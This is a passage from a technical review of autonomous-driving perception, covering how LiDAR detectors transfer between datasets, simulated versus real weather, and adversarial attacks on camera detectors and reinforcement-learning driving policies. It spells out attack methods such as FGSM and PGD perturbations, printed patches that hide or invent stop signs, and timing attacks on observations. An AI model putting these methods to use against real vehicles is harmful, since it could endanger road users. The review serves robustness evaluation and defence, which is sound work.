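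Small errors in a box's size can make a detection fail because they multiply across dimensions. Suppose a predicted box lies entirely inside the true one but is 12% too small in length, width and height. The overlap is 0.88³, or 68%, and the detection fails. KITTI's bird's-eye score ignores height, so the overlap there would be 0.88², or 77%, and the detection would pass. In the experiment, the KITTI-trained detector scored 43.9 on Waymo in the bird's-eye view, compared with 12.3 in 3D.

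Wang and colleagues measured the effect of size alone by giving every roughly correct box the true size of its car, without changing its position or direction. The KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo rose from 12.3 to 63.0, closing 91% of the gap to the Waymo-trained detector. For the Waymo-trained detector on KITTI, the correction closed 85% of the gap. Both percentages are somewhat too high, because detectors trained on the dataset being tested also make size errors, which Wang and colleagues did not correct. On Argoverse, the corrected KITTI-trained detector scored 50.9, higher than the Argoverse-trained detector's 44.2.

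A real car doesn't know the true size of the vehicles around it, so the team also tried corrections that need less information:

| Correction | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| Add the average size difference to each predicted box | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Resize the cars in the training data and continue training | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Continue training on ten labelled scenes from the new dataset | 55.3 | 51.8 |
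| Train on the new dataset from the start | 67.9 | 68.9 |

Changing the output boxes barely helped in one direction and made results worse in the other. The detector's boxes already shift slightly towards the local car size, so adding the full average difference overcorrects. Resizing the training cars, along with the laser points on them, recovered about two thirds of the loss on Waymo. This needs only the average dimensions of local cars, which a vehicle registry could supply, though in the main experiments the team took them from the target dataset.

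### Is car size really the cause?

Newer detectors still lose accuracy when they are tested on a dataset they weren't trained on. In *FIND*, Li, Hu and Duan (2026) tested a version of SECOND on KITTI. It scored 73.45 when trained on KITTI, 26.74 when trained on Waymo and 13.78 when trained on nuScenes. The KITTI-trained version averaged 54.95 on Robo3D's KITTI-C at the heaviest severity level. Training on a different dataset therefore lowered the score by 47 to 60 points, while heavy simulated corruption lowered it by less than 19. The Waymo-trained version averaged 14.41 on heavily corrupted KITTI data.

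FIND is a test-time adaptation method, so the detector keeps adjusting to unlabelled scans as they arrive. It raised the two transfer scores to 54.66 and 67.09, but it took 194 milliseconds per scan on a fast graphics card, about twice the time between scans on KITTI's car. With a detector first trained on Waymo, it reached only 33.99 on the heavily corrupted set.

A much simpler change can do nearly as well. Many detectors start from an anchor, a template box of fixed size, and predict how each object differs from it. In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed the anchor after training, without changing the network. For SECOND, trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, AP for cars rose from 16.41 to 66.81. PV-RCNN improved less, from 9.69 to 40.86. They chose the anchors by testing them on KITTI's labelled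 validation data, so these scores show what the networks can do, but a tester shouldn't expect them in a city without labels.

The best anchor was always smaller than the one used in training, even when cars in the new dataset were larger. So although this result seems to confirm the explanation based on car size, the anchor must also be compensating for something else.

*GBlobs* (2025) points to the input coordinates as a cause of the failure. Detectors usually receive each point's absolute position relative to the scanner, and those positions follow different patterns on different recording vehicles. GBlobs replaces them with a description of the local shape formed by neighbouring points. With this change, and without any information about German car sizes, a Waymo-trained Voxel R-CNN detector scored 78.75 for cars on KITTI instead of 19.27, averaged over the three difficulty levels. The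 predicted boxes are clearly the wrong size when the detector fails, but this may be largely because training tied the shape of a car to one recording vehicle's coordinates.

A tester choosing between detectors needs to know whether their ranking on one dataset holds on another. *GBlobs* compares three detectors trained on KITTI. From worst to best, the order was PointPillars, SECOND and Part-A2 on both KITTI (77.11, 78.68 and 79.16) and Waymo (40.86, 42.45 and 49.76), but three detectors are too few to establish a rule. The Waymo scores use a looser overlap threshold of 50%, so the true losses are larger than the differences between these scores.

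Results from the same work suggest that KITTI is less suitable for training than for testing. Another detector, CenterPoint, got a mean AP of 43.0 on KITTI over cars, pedestrians and cyclists when trained on ONCE, a Chinese dataset. That is close to the 47.4 it got when trained on KITTI, but the KITTI-trained version got only 9.9 on ONCE, 3.0 on Waymo and 1.6 on nuScenes.

Camera detectors have similar trouble with new datasets. *MonoCT* (2025) found that single-camera models trained on nuScenes or Lyft did significantly worse on KITTI, even at a 50% overlap threshold.

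### Changing the LiDAR

Two datasets usually differ in scanner, location and traffic all at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a loss comes from the scanner. One solution is to delete beams from KITTI's scans, as Robo3D does in its cross-sensor corruption, so that only the number of beams changes. Eskandar and colleagues did the same, but also chose a pair of separately recorded datasets, Waymo and nuScenes, because their cars have similar sizes.

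They then tried a remedy, which was to delete beams at random from some of the training scans. The results for PV-RCNN on cars are:

| Test data | Ordinary training | Training with deleted beams | Trained on the target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI cut to 32 beams | 77.62 | 82.72 | 81.45 |
| KITTI cut to 16 beams | 54.07 | 71.57 | 72.71 |
| nuScenes, after training on Waymo | 20.36 | 23.97 | 37.85 |

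The remedy closes 94% of the gap on 16-beam KITTI, but only 21% on nuScenes. As Eskandar and colleagues point out, deleting beams in training reproduces the KITTI test exactly. A real change of scanner alters more than the number of beams. Waymo's main scanner spreads 64 beams over a vertical range of 20 degrees, while the nuScenes scanner spreads 32 over 40 degrees. If the beams were evenly spaced, the gap between neighbouring beams at 50 metres would be about 27 centimetres on Waymo and 1.1 metres on nuScenes. Five or six beams from the first scanner would hit a car 1.5 metres tall at that distance, compared with one or two from the second.

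GBlobs was very effective on KITTI but raised the car score on nuScenes only from 19.13 to 20.08. The gain was small because the detector sorts the points into small cells, and 94% of those cells in nuScenes held just one or two points, too few to describe a shape.

Moving to a better scanner is easier. Every detector that Eskandar and colleagues trained on 16-beam KITTI data scored higher on the full 64 beams than on 16. Wang and colleagues had earlier found the same with separately recorded data, where the detector trained on nuScenes scored 21.2 on nuScenes and 30.8 on Waymo.

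Mounting height matters because the scanner is the origin of the coordinates. If a team mounts it 30 centimetres higher, every point on the road gets a height value 30 centimetres lower. Researchers often shift one dataset to match the other before testing. *MUSDA* (2026), a study of detectors that combine LiDAR and cameras, reports that aligning the coordinates raised the score for cars from 25.8 to 34.2 in the transfer from nuScenes to Waymo. Also removing the intensity of the laser returns raised it to 44.0, but the two steps together lowered the score for pedestrians from 17.3 to 12.2. Two papers can therefore report very different scores for the same transfer if only one of them aligned the data first.

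### Real rain and snow

Eskandar and colleagues also tested nine detectors on scans recorded in the rain in Kirkland, Washington. PV-RCNN, trained on Waymo, scored 71.22 for vehicles on Waymo and 55.48 in Kirkland. For pedestrians, its score fell from 67.72 to 22.20.

Detectors trained on Waymo's mostly clear recordings did at least as well in Kirkland as detectors trained on Kirkland's own rainy scans. Eskandar and colleagues infer that rain makes objects hard to distinguish regardless of how a detector was trained. A simpler explanation for part of the result is the amount of training data. Kirkland has 21,000 labelled pedestrians for training and Waymo has 2.2 million, so even the fifth of Waymo's data that the team used has about twenty times as many pedestrians. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of labels.

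*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained PV-RCNN on mixtures of clear scans, simulated snow and real snow from CADC, a Canadian winter-driving dataset. Adding some of the real snow scans to the clear ones greatly improved detection of every type of object. Simulated snow helped most when combined with the real scans. A simulator can evidently be useful for training even if it isn't accurate enough to replace a test in real snow.

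Developers of weather simulators often support them with statistical comparisons to real data. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that generated and real scans agree closely on several measures, and that training on the generated scans improves detection. Neither result establishes that the best detector in simulated snow would also be the best in real snow, because that requires running the same detectors in both.

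### The same detectors in simulated and real fog

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, did this for fog. Their real data came from DENSE, also known as Seeing Through Fog, whose creators drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe. He and colleagues selected 442 foggy samples and tested detectors trained on KITTI without adapting them. They also give scores on Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C. DiffFusion is their own detector, which tries to restore the damaged image and point cloud before combining them. All values are for cars at moderate difficulty:

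| Detector | Clean KITTI | Simulated fog (KITTI-C) | Real fog (DENSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 84.39 | 79.47 | 13.75 |
| SECOND | 81.59 | 74.10 | 30.46 |
| DiffFusion | 85.14 | 73.37 | 31.89 |
| PointRCNN | 80.57 | 72.14 | 28.60 |
| Part-A2 | 82.45 | 71.61 | 21.30 |
| PointPillars | 78.41 | 64.28 | 23.94 |
| Focals Conv | 85.88 | 44.55 | 4.25 |

The detectors' ranking in simulated fog does not carry over well to real fog. PV-RCNN is the best detector in simulated fog and the second worst in real fog. The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.39 for all seven detectors and −0.10 for the five that use only LiDAR. Clean KITTI scores predict the real-fog ranking even less well, with a correlation of −0.32 for the seven. Simulated fog did expose the weakness of Focals Conv, the fusion model with the highest clean score, which also came last in real fog.

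He and colleagues attribute the losses to the difference between synthetic and real fog, but their experiment can't isolate that cause. DENSE was also recorded with a different vehicle in a different place, and they report no clear-weather scores on it. Changing only the dataset more than halved the score of Wang and colleagues' KITTI-trained detector on each of the other four datasets. PV-RCNN's fall behind SECOND may also have little to do with fog, since PV-RCNN finished far behind SECOND when Eskandar and colleagues moved both detectors from Waymo to KITTI and tuned their anchors. He and colleagues also used a different overlap requirement on DENSE, only 50%, which should have made the test easier.

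A better experiment would record the same roads from the same car in clear weather and in fog, add simulated fog to copies of the clear recordings, and score every detector on all three sets. The difference between the drops in score from real and simulated fog would measure the simulator's error. Until several teams have done this, a tester has little reason to trust a ranking from simulated fog, especially when the leading detectors are only a few points apart.

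### What recordings leave out

Real recordings add weather and places that KITTI lacks, but some dangers are too rare to appear in them. Even cyclists are scarce in KITTI's training data, where Eskandar and colleagues count only 734 labelled cyclists, compared with about 14,000 cars. Suppose a driver meets a mattress on the road once every 10,000 kilometres on average. A project that drives 10,000 kilometres then has a 37% chance of never recording one, and it would need to drive about 500,000 kilometres to record fifty. KITTI's official detection scores also cover only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so missing the mattress would not lower a detector's score.

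A detector can also lose points for disagreeing with a wrong label. For a 4-metre car, KITTI's 70% rule allows a forward error of about 70 centimetres. If the annotator has placed the box 30 centimetres too far back, the detector's box can be only about 40 centimetres ahead of the car's true position before it counts as a miss. Consistent differences in labelling between two datasets can look like a failure to transfer. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that most boxes fitted tightly around the laser points, which supports their view that the cars themselves differed in size. Datasets can also define categories differently, which *UniFlow* (2025) suggests is one reason why training a detector on several datasets at once is so difficult.

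In fog, simulation has an advantage over real recordings because its labels include cars that the fog hides completely. An annotator labeling a real recording may not notice such a car. The score then doesn't penalize the detector for missing it, and some of the worst failures go uncounted.

Average precision (AP) treats a dataset as a collection of separate frames, so it can hide faults that build up during a drive. Suppose road salt gradually covers a scanner over two hours, and AP falls steadily from 80 to 20. The average is about 50, the same as for a detector that stays at 50, but only the car with the salted scanner needs to stop and clean its sensor. A tester can see the difference by recording the whole drive and plotting AP against time.

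The order of frames matters even more for detectors that adapt as they drive, because each update affects how they handle the next scan. In the *FIND* experiments, a Waymo-trained detector scored 10.23 on KITTI scans with heavy motion blur when it did not adapt, and 7.38 when it adapted using an older method called Tent.

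## Attacking perception and measuring what it does to the driving

Fog and road salt expose a detector's weak points only by chance, but an attacker looks for them. The result of an attack test therefore depends on what the tester lets the attacker know and change. A detector may withstand an attacker who has only seen the car from outside but fail against one who has its code.

### What defines an attack

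*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's code and training data and can calculate how any change to an image affects the output. A black-box attacker sees only the system's inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker knows some parts of the system, such as the camera's settings. Attackers without access to the target model usually design the attack on a similar model, called a surrogate, and rely on it working on the target too. Black-box tests better represent what a stranger could do to an ordinary car, but white-box tests come closer to the worst case.

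A perturbation changes nearly every pixel slightly, within the budget ε. To use it on the road, an attacker would have to break into the car's software and alter the images between the camera and the detector. A patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area, so its budget limits its size. An attacker can print it and stick it on a sign. Attacks on LiDAR add or remove laser returns, or use an object whose shape causes detection errors.

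The attacker's goal may be to hide an object, invent one or move one:

- In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a patch on an A4 sheet and the detector missed them completely. With a blank sheet, it had found the same person with over 90% confidence. The pedestrian stood still and faced the camera.
- *PhysPatch* (2025) shows an inconspicuous patch that led GPT-4o, a general model for text and images, to report a stop sign that was not there.
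- In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern on a car shifts the position at which a detector places that car as the viewing angle changes. The car behind then brakes for a lane change that isn't happening.

### Calculating a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and two co-workers published in 2015, needs only one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

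Here x is the image, y is the set of correct labels and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each value, so every pixel changes by the full budget ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

With a budget of 4 on the 0–255 brightness scale, a pixel with brightness 120 and a gradient of +0.03 goes to 124, and one with brightness 80 and a gradient of −0.002 goes to 76. Together, these changes raise the loss by about 4 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.002 = 0.128. That is tiny, but an image may have a million such values, and the method makes all their effects add up. If each value moved up or down by 4 at random, most of the effects would cancel. With a million gradients of equal size, the typical change in loss would be about a thousandth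 as large.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), from a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and co-workers, takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, y)) )

The clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. With ε = 4 and α = 3, the pixel at 120 first goes to 123. If its gradient is still positive there, the next step would take it to 126, and the clip brings it back to 124. If the gradient is now negative, the pixel returns to 120. FGSM cannot reverse a change in this way because it calculates the gradient only once, so PGD usually finds a more damaging image within the same ε.

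### Scoring the detector and the driving separately

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, used KITTI to test whether a large loss of AP, the detection score, means more dangerous driving. They attacked two detectors, Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, which estimate distance by comparing the images from a pair of cameras. For each setting, they passed the boxes detected in 600 KITTI scenes to a planner. A separate network identified moving objects, and another classified the scene as a street or a highway, which determined the speed. The planner looked for a path to a point 15 metres away, either in the same lane or an adjacent one.

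The team counted how often the planner found a path and how often that path led to a collision. The safe driving rate is the share of all scenes in which the planner found a collision-free path. If the planner finds a path in 90% of scenes and 2% of those paths end in a collision, the rate is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88%.

For the perturbations, Zhang and colleagues used PGD with one to four steps of size 0.4 or 1. The formula in their paper clips each step instead of the total, so the step size times the number of steps sets the real budget, which is at most 4. The patches had a radius of 38 pixels, and the team optimised a separate one for each detector with full knowledge of it. They placed each patch either anywhere in the image or on the side where the car was heading. The table gives the safe driving rates in per cent:

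| Attack | DSGN: left | DSGN: straight | DSGN: right | Stereo R-CNN: left | Stereo R-CNN: straight | Stereo R-CNN: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 95.8 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 95.3 | 82.1 |
| Strongest perturbation | 86.4 | 95.6 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 87.4 | 73.0 |
| Patch anywhere | 87.7 | 95.8 | 82.6 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 65.9 |
| Patch where the car is heading | 87.5 | 95.8 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 54.7 | 71.2 |

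The weakest perturbation, a single step of 0.4, cut DSGN's moderate-level AP from 52.98 to 14.45. After three steps its AP was almost zero, but its safe driving rate had fallen by at most 1.5 points. The patches, by contrast, reduced Stereo R-CNN's safe driving rate far more than its AP. When the car was driving straight, a patch in its path lowered moderate-level AP only from 38.20 to 35.23 but cut the safe driving rate from 95.3% to 54.7%.

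Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the false detections appear. The perturbations made both detectors report many ghost objects, almost all of them beside the road. AP counts every ghost as an error, but a planner can ignore those beside the road. The perturbations also shifted the boxes around real cars slightly, which can fail KITTI's 70% overlap rule without blocking a lane. A patch produces only one or two ghosts, which hardly affect AP, but one of them may appear directly in front of the car.

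To find out why the ghost cars tended to appear off the road, the team replaced the roadside texture in some images with that of the road surface, and the ghosts there disappeared. This supports their view that a perturbation can create a false car more easily from a complicated background, such as leaves and fences, than from smooth asphalt.

DSGN was the safer detector under both kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a component that pools image features over areas of several sizes. They traced a patch's effect through both networks. The effect spread across most of the image in Stereo R-CNN, but in DSGN it shrank back to the area of the patch after this component. They did not test DSGN without the component, so other differences between the detectors may have contributed.

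The claim that perturbations barely affect safety needs a qualification, because collisions can rise sharply while the safe driving rate stays near 90%. For a move to the right, the strongest perturbation raised DSGN's collision rate from 1.7% to 5.9% of planned paths, or from about 9 collisions to 30 in 600 scenes. Stereo R-CNN's collisions rose from about 17 to 56. The patch attack on Stereo R-CNN mostly stopped the planner from finding any path. Scenes without a path rose from about 22 to 255, and collisions rose from about 6 to 16. A car with no path might brake hard unnecessarily, which is dangerous in traffic but not the same as driving into someone.

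The figures for randomly placed patches are also inconsistent. A second table splits these attacks on Stereo R-CNN by whether the patch was on the side where the car was heading, and gives safe driving rates of 74.4% and 90.1%. The overall average in the first table is 71.6%, which is lower than both.

This experiment measures more than a detection score, but it isn't a closed-loop test, because the planner works from a single moment in the recording and never receives a new image. Driving the 15 metres at 25 km/h takes about two seconds, in which KITTI's cameras would record about 20 more frames. A real car could detect in the next frame that the ghost had gone.

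### Five missed frames

Whether a wrong detection matters depends on how long it lasts. At ten frames a second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 1.39 metres between frames. If its detector misses the vehicle ahead for five frames in a row, the car travels 6.9 metres without detecting that vehicle.

A score that treats each frame separately cannot distinguish between two detectors that miss the car ahead equally often, even if one loses it for longer at a time. Suppose two detectors each miss the car in 10% of frames. The first detector's misses are independent. In 100 frames it has about nine gaps, or runs of consecutive misses, but only one gap in 10,000 lasts at least five frames (0.1⁴, since the first miss has already happened). The second detector's misses cluster, with an 80% chance that each miss is followed by another. It has about two gaps in 100 frames, but 41% of them last at least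 five frames (0.8⁴).

Most driving systems cover short gaps in detection with a tracker, which keeps a record of each object and estimates where it has moved. In settings that developers use for two open driving systems, the tracker drops an object after six consecutive misses in Apollo and five in Autoware. Under the Apollo setting, the 6.9-metre gap does no harm if the tracker is already following the car, but one more missed frame would remove the car from the planner's input. An attacker must therefore keep an object hidden without interruption. For this reason, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* also compares how long each patch keeps a pedestrian undetected.

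### Stop signs in a complete driving system

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors. They printed the signs at full size, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then reproduced these miss rates in a simulator, where a car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controls drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

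The most effective attack made the detector it targeted miss the stop sign in 71% of frames, but no attack made the car run the sign in any of the ten runs at each speed. The attacks worked best when the car was far from the sign, and the car detected it in time as it got closer. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

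The 71% is also misleading because it comes from YOLO v2, an older detector that could not find an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 66% with no attack, so the patch added only about five percentage points.

Zero violations is not a general result either. When the simulated car braked more gently, at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6, one of the existing attacks caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs at 35 mph, depending on the tracker. This happened because the car needs 36 metres to stop from that speed with the gentler braking, instead of about 20, and at 36 metres the attack hid the sign almost completely. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, used without any redesign, also caused collisions in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds.

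Wang and colleagues then redesigned the stop-sign attacks for the distances at which the car still has time to stop, assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%, with rates ranging from 10% to 100% across detectors and speeds.

The simulation may also have made hiding harder than it is on a road. The team deleted detections at random, frame by frame, at the measured miss rate. At a rate of 60%, the chance that any given six frames in a row are all misses is 4.7%. If a real patch tends to work for a second and then fail for a second, long gaps in detection would be much more common at the same rate. The team could have tested this by replaying the actual sequence of detections and misses from its videos.

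### Signs in front of commercial cars

Ningfei Wang and several of the same researchers later tested the attacks on four commercially sold cars of model years 2023 and 2024 (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They did not reveal which result belongs to which model. Using three published methods and two surrogate detectors, they tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car reads both kinds of sign and the other three read one each, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector.

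The attack failed in all three runs in 28 of the 30 cases. It succeeded in all three runs in the other two, which both involved a stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred their attacks between research models.

The researchers found one likely reason by showing each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removing it, waiting up to a minute and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These cars store a detected sign's location until they have passed it, much longer than an ordinary tracker would. An attacker therefore has to succeed only once to make a car detect a fake sign, but throughout the approach to hide a real one.

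If an attack works with probability x on each of m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, the chances of success are

hiding: xᵐ  inventing: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 50% and five stretches, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and inventing succeeds 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to attacks that were designed with full knowledge of the research detectors they targeted. The success rate of one hiding method fell from 57% to 7%. For another method that can both hide and invent, the success rate for hiding fell from 87% to 45%, while the rate for inventing reached 88%.

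Memory cannot explain all of the results, though. All six attacks on stop-sign recognition failed on the one car without memory, and the only car on which any attack succeeded had it.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. A car that can read a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to memorise it has about 22 chances to do so at 5 mph, but fewer than four at 30 mph. By the formula, an attack that works 90% of the time on each stretch would hide the sign in about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and about two thirds at 30 mph. The formula again assumes independence, so hiding is easier than it predicts if a patch that works at 30 metres tends to work at 20 metres too.

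Three runs per combination are also very few. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Many more runs would have taken so long that the sunlight changed, which affects printed patterns. Wang and colleagues also judged success by the sign shown on the dashboard, not by how the car drove, so the two successes do not show that a car would have run a stop sign.

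Other researchers have reported more success on commercial systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes signs that consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. *SwitchPatch* (2025) recounts an earlier attack that displayed phantom objects for a split second, which researchers confirmed on a Tesla and on the Mobileye 630 driver-assistance system. Such a brief image could make a system detect a sign that isn't there, though it would be too brief to hide a real one.

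### LiDAR and sensor fusion

A car can check its camera against a second sensor, such as LiDAR. A patch that makes a camera detector report a car in an empty lane produces no matching LiDAR points. But attackers can target LiDAR too. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on car perception, lists research on both removing real objects from LiDAR scans and adding false ones.

Zhang (2022), in *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, developed a check that compares the depth measured by different combinations of sensors. With one LiDAR and n cameras, it can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors, which would be two on KITTI's four-camera car. The check looks for light that dazzles a camera or adds false laser returns, because both distort the measured depth. It would probably miss a patch on a real stop sign, which changes how the sign is classified but not its measured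 depth.

Yulong Cao and co-workers published an attack in 2021 that uses a physical object to evade camera and LiDAR at once. Wang and colleagues cite it in their stop-sign study when they warn that cross-checking is not a complete defence, although they expect cross-checking to make the whole system harder to attack.

### Do attacks rarely affect the driving?

The results so far give some support to the view that attacks on perception seldom change what a car does, but an attack in *Dynamic Deception* sometimes made a simulated car stop. The tests ran in CARLA, with a recent model called Transfuser++ driving, and used a pattern that detectors classify as a stop sign. The car did not stop in any of ten runs when one pedestrian wore the pattern at the roadside, or when two pedestrians stood still with half of it each. When the two walked along with the car and stayed in its view, it stopped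 in up to half of the runs. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues built the pattern on a surrogate detector, so they did not need access to the driving model, but they knew the camera's settings and tested only in clear midday light.

The view therefore fits attacks optimised for single frames, but it fits attacks designed for the whole approach much less well, as the redesigned stop signs and the walking pedestrians both show. A failed attack is weak evidence that a system is safe, because the next attacker can change the method. It is better evidence that the particular attack is not an urgent threat to that car.

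The effect of an attack on driving also depends on the task. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) contrasts the stop-sign results with work by Takami Sato and co-workers, whose patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could have reacted. A lane-centring system steers continuously, so it has less opportunity to wait for a better view than a car approaching a stop sign. Systems that plan directly from images can also be vulnerable, but to varying degrees. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch succeeded against all four planners on one recorded drive but had little effect on one of them across the full set of drives.

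## Disturbing what a reinforcement-learning driver observes

Researchers who attack a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning usually change the observation itself, which in most driving studies is a short list of positions and speeds, and count the collisions in a simulator. These attacks skip the detector, tracker and planner that a patch on a stop sign has to get past before it affects the driving.

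An attack on a car's observations can cause harm after it ends. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s has to stop at a junction 10 metres ahead, which requires braking at 5 m/s². If an attacker makes the junction look clear for half a second, the car covers 5 of those metres without braking and then needs to brake at 10 m/s². Cars in the driving simulations described below cannot brake harder than 7.6 m/s², so the car enters the junction even if every later observation is correct. The same attack on an empty road would have had no effect. An attacker can therefore do more harm by waiting for the right moment, which isn't possible when attacking single recorded frames.

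### A decision problem with false observations

Reinforcement learning usually treats driving as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to this model. (They are not the team that attacked stereo detectors on KITTI.) Each step of their state-adversarial decision process runs as follows:

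1. The world is in state s.
2. The adversary replaces s with a false state ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of allowed replacements.
3. The policy chooses an action based on ν(s).
4. The world moves on from the true state s.

B(s) usually contains every state within ε of the true one. For a policy that never changes, the expected return under the worst possible adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ r + γ · V(next state) ]

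Here the policy acts on the false state ŝ, but the reward r and the next state depend on the true state s. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The adversary picks the false state that leaves the driver with the lowest total discounted reward, even if another would do more immediate harm. Choosing false states is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, with the false state as the action and the driver's loss as the reward, so a tester can train an attacker in the same way as a driver.

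In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that under the strongest adversary such a policy does not always exist, even among policies that act partly at random. Their proof uses a small example in which improving the result from one state worsens it from another. It covers stationary policies, which use only the current observation and follow the same rule at every step.

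The same conflict can arise at a junction. Suppose a car can turn safely if the oncoming vehicle is 35 metres away but not if it is 30 metres away, and the adversary can make both distances look like 32. The policy must then respond the same way to both. If it turns, it crashes when the vehicle is 30 metres away, and if it waits, it misses a safe turn when the vehicle is 35 metres away. A designer can still look for the policy with the best average result over both cases. A policy with memory might also detect that the oncoming vehicle has moved implausibly between frames, but the proof does not cover this possibility.

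A second theorem limits the damage. The loss in expected return is at most α times the largest change that the adversary can cause in the policy's action probabilities, measured from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap), where

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward in one step)

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800. The discounted return then lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The theorem gives a tighter limit only if the attack changes the action probabilities by less than about 1%. That is too loose to certify a car, but the theorem supports training a policy with a penalty for changing its action when the observation changes slightly.

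### What ε means in metres

The effect of an ε of 0.05 depends on how the developers scaled the inputs, often to numbers between about −1 and 1. If an input of 1 stands for 100 metres, an ε of 0.05 can shift a car's observed position by 5 metres, more than the length of a Volkswagen Golf. Two of the driving studies below include vehicles up to 200 metres away, so 1 might also stand for 200 metres, which would double the shift. The top speed in these studies is 15 m/s.

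| ε | Shift if 1 = 100 m | Shift if 1 = 200 m | Change in speed if 1 = 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 m | 2 m | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.03 | 3 m | 6 m | 0.45 m/s |
| 0.05 | 5 m | 10 m | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.07 | 7 m | 14 m | 1.05 m/s |

These scales are assumptions, because the studies do not report theirs. If the researchers had left the distances in metres, an ε of 0.05 would be 5 centimetres. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) sets its budget in the original units, which gives ε a physical meaning but makes it specific to each environment.

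A real fault can shift a car's observed position by 5 metres. Random error in a LiDAR's distance measurement is normally a few centimetres, but a single camera can easily be wrong by several metres at long range. Delay can cause an error just as large. If the position of a car approaching at 15 m/s reaches the policy a third of a second late, the car appears 5 metres farther away than it is, which is also the more dangerous direction for an error.

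The budget limits the change to each number in the observation separately, so an attacker can change all of them at once, for example by making one car appear closer and another farther away while changing both cars' observed speeds. Ordinary sensor noise is very unlikely to produce the most harmful combination of changes, let alone at the most harmful moment.

The budget also leaves out missed detections, an ordinary fault. If a detector misses a car 40 metres away, the policy's list might show an empty slot, perhaps coded as a car at the 200-metre limit. On the 200-metre scale, this is a change of 0.8, far more than any ε in the table. A policy that withstands every change of up to 0.05 could still pull out in front of a car that its detector has missed.

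A human attacker would need to rewrite the list while the car is driving. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such attacks as impractical because they require direct access to the car's perception modules. Somebody with that access might be able to send false commands to the brakes instead. Policies with several sensors add another difficulty because earlier attacks assumed access to every sensor, as *STA* (2026) points out. These tests are therefore more useful for measuring how badly errors of a given size could affect a policy than for estimating the risk from hackers.

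### From random noise to planned attacks

Random noise is the weakest attack on a policy, as it is on a detector. The next strongest attack uses FGSM or PGD to calculate a harmful change separately at each moment. According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a team led by Huang, working with Atari games, was the first to show systematically that such changes can mislead policies.

Zhang and colleagues compared random noise with several gradient attacks on three simulated walking robots, which they had trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The attacks differ in what they try to achieve:

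- The critic attack looks for a false observation that lowers the expected return according to a network left over from the robot's training.
- The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the action most, without considering whether the new action is harmful.
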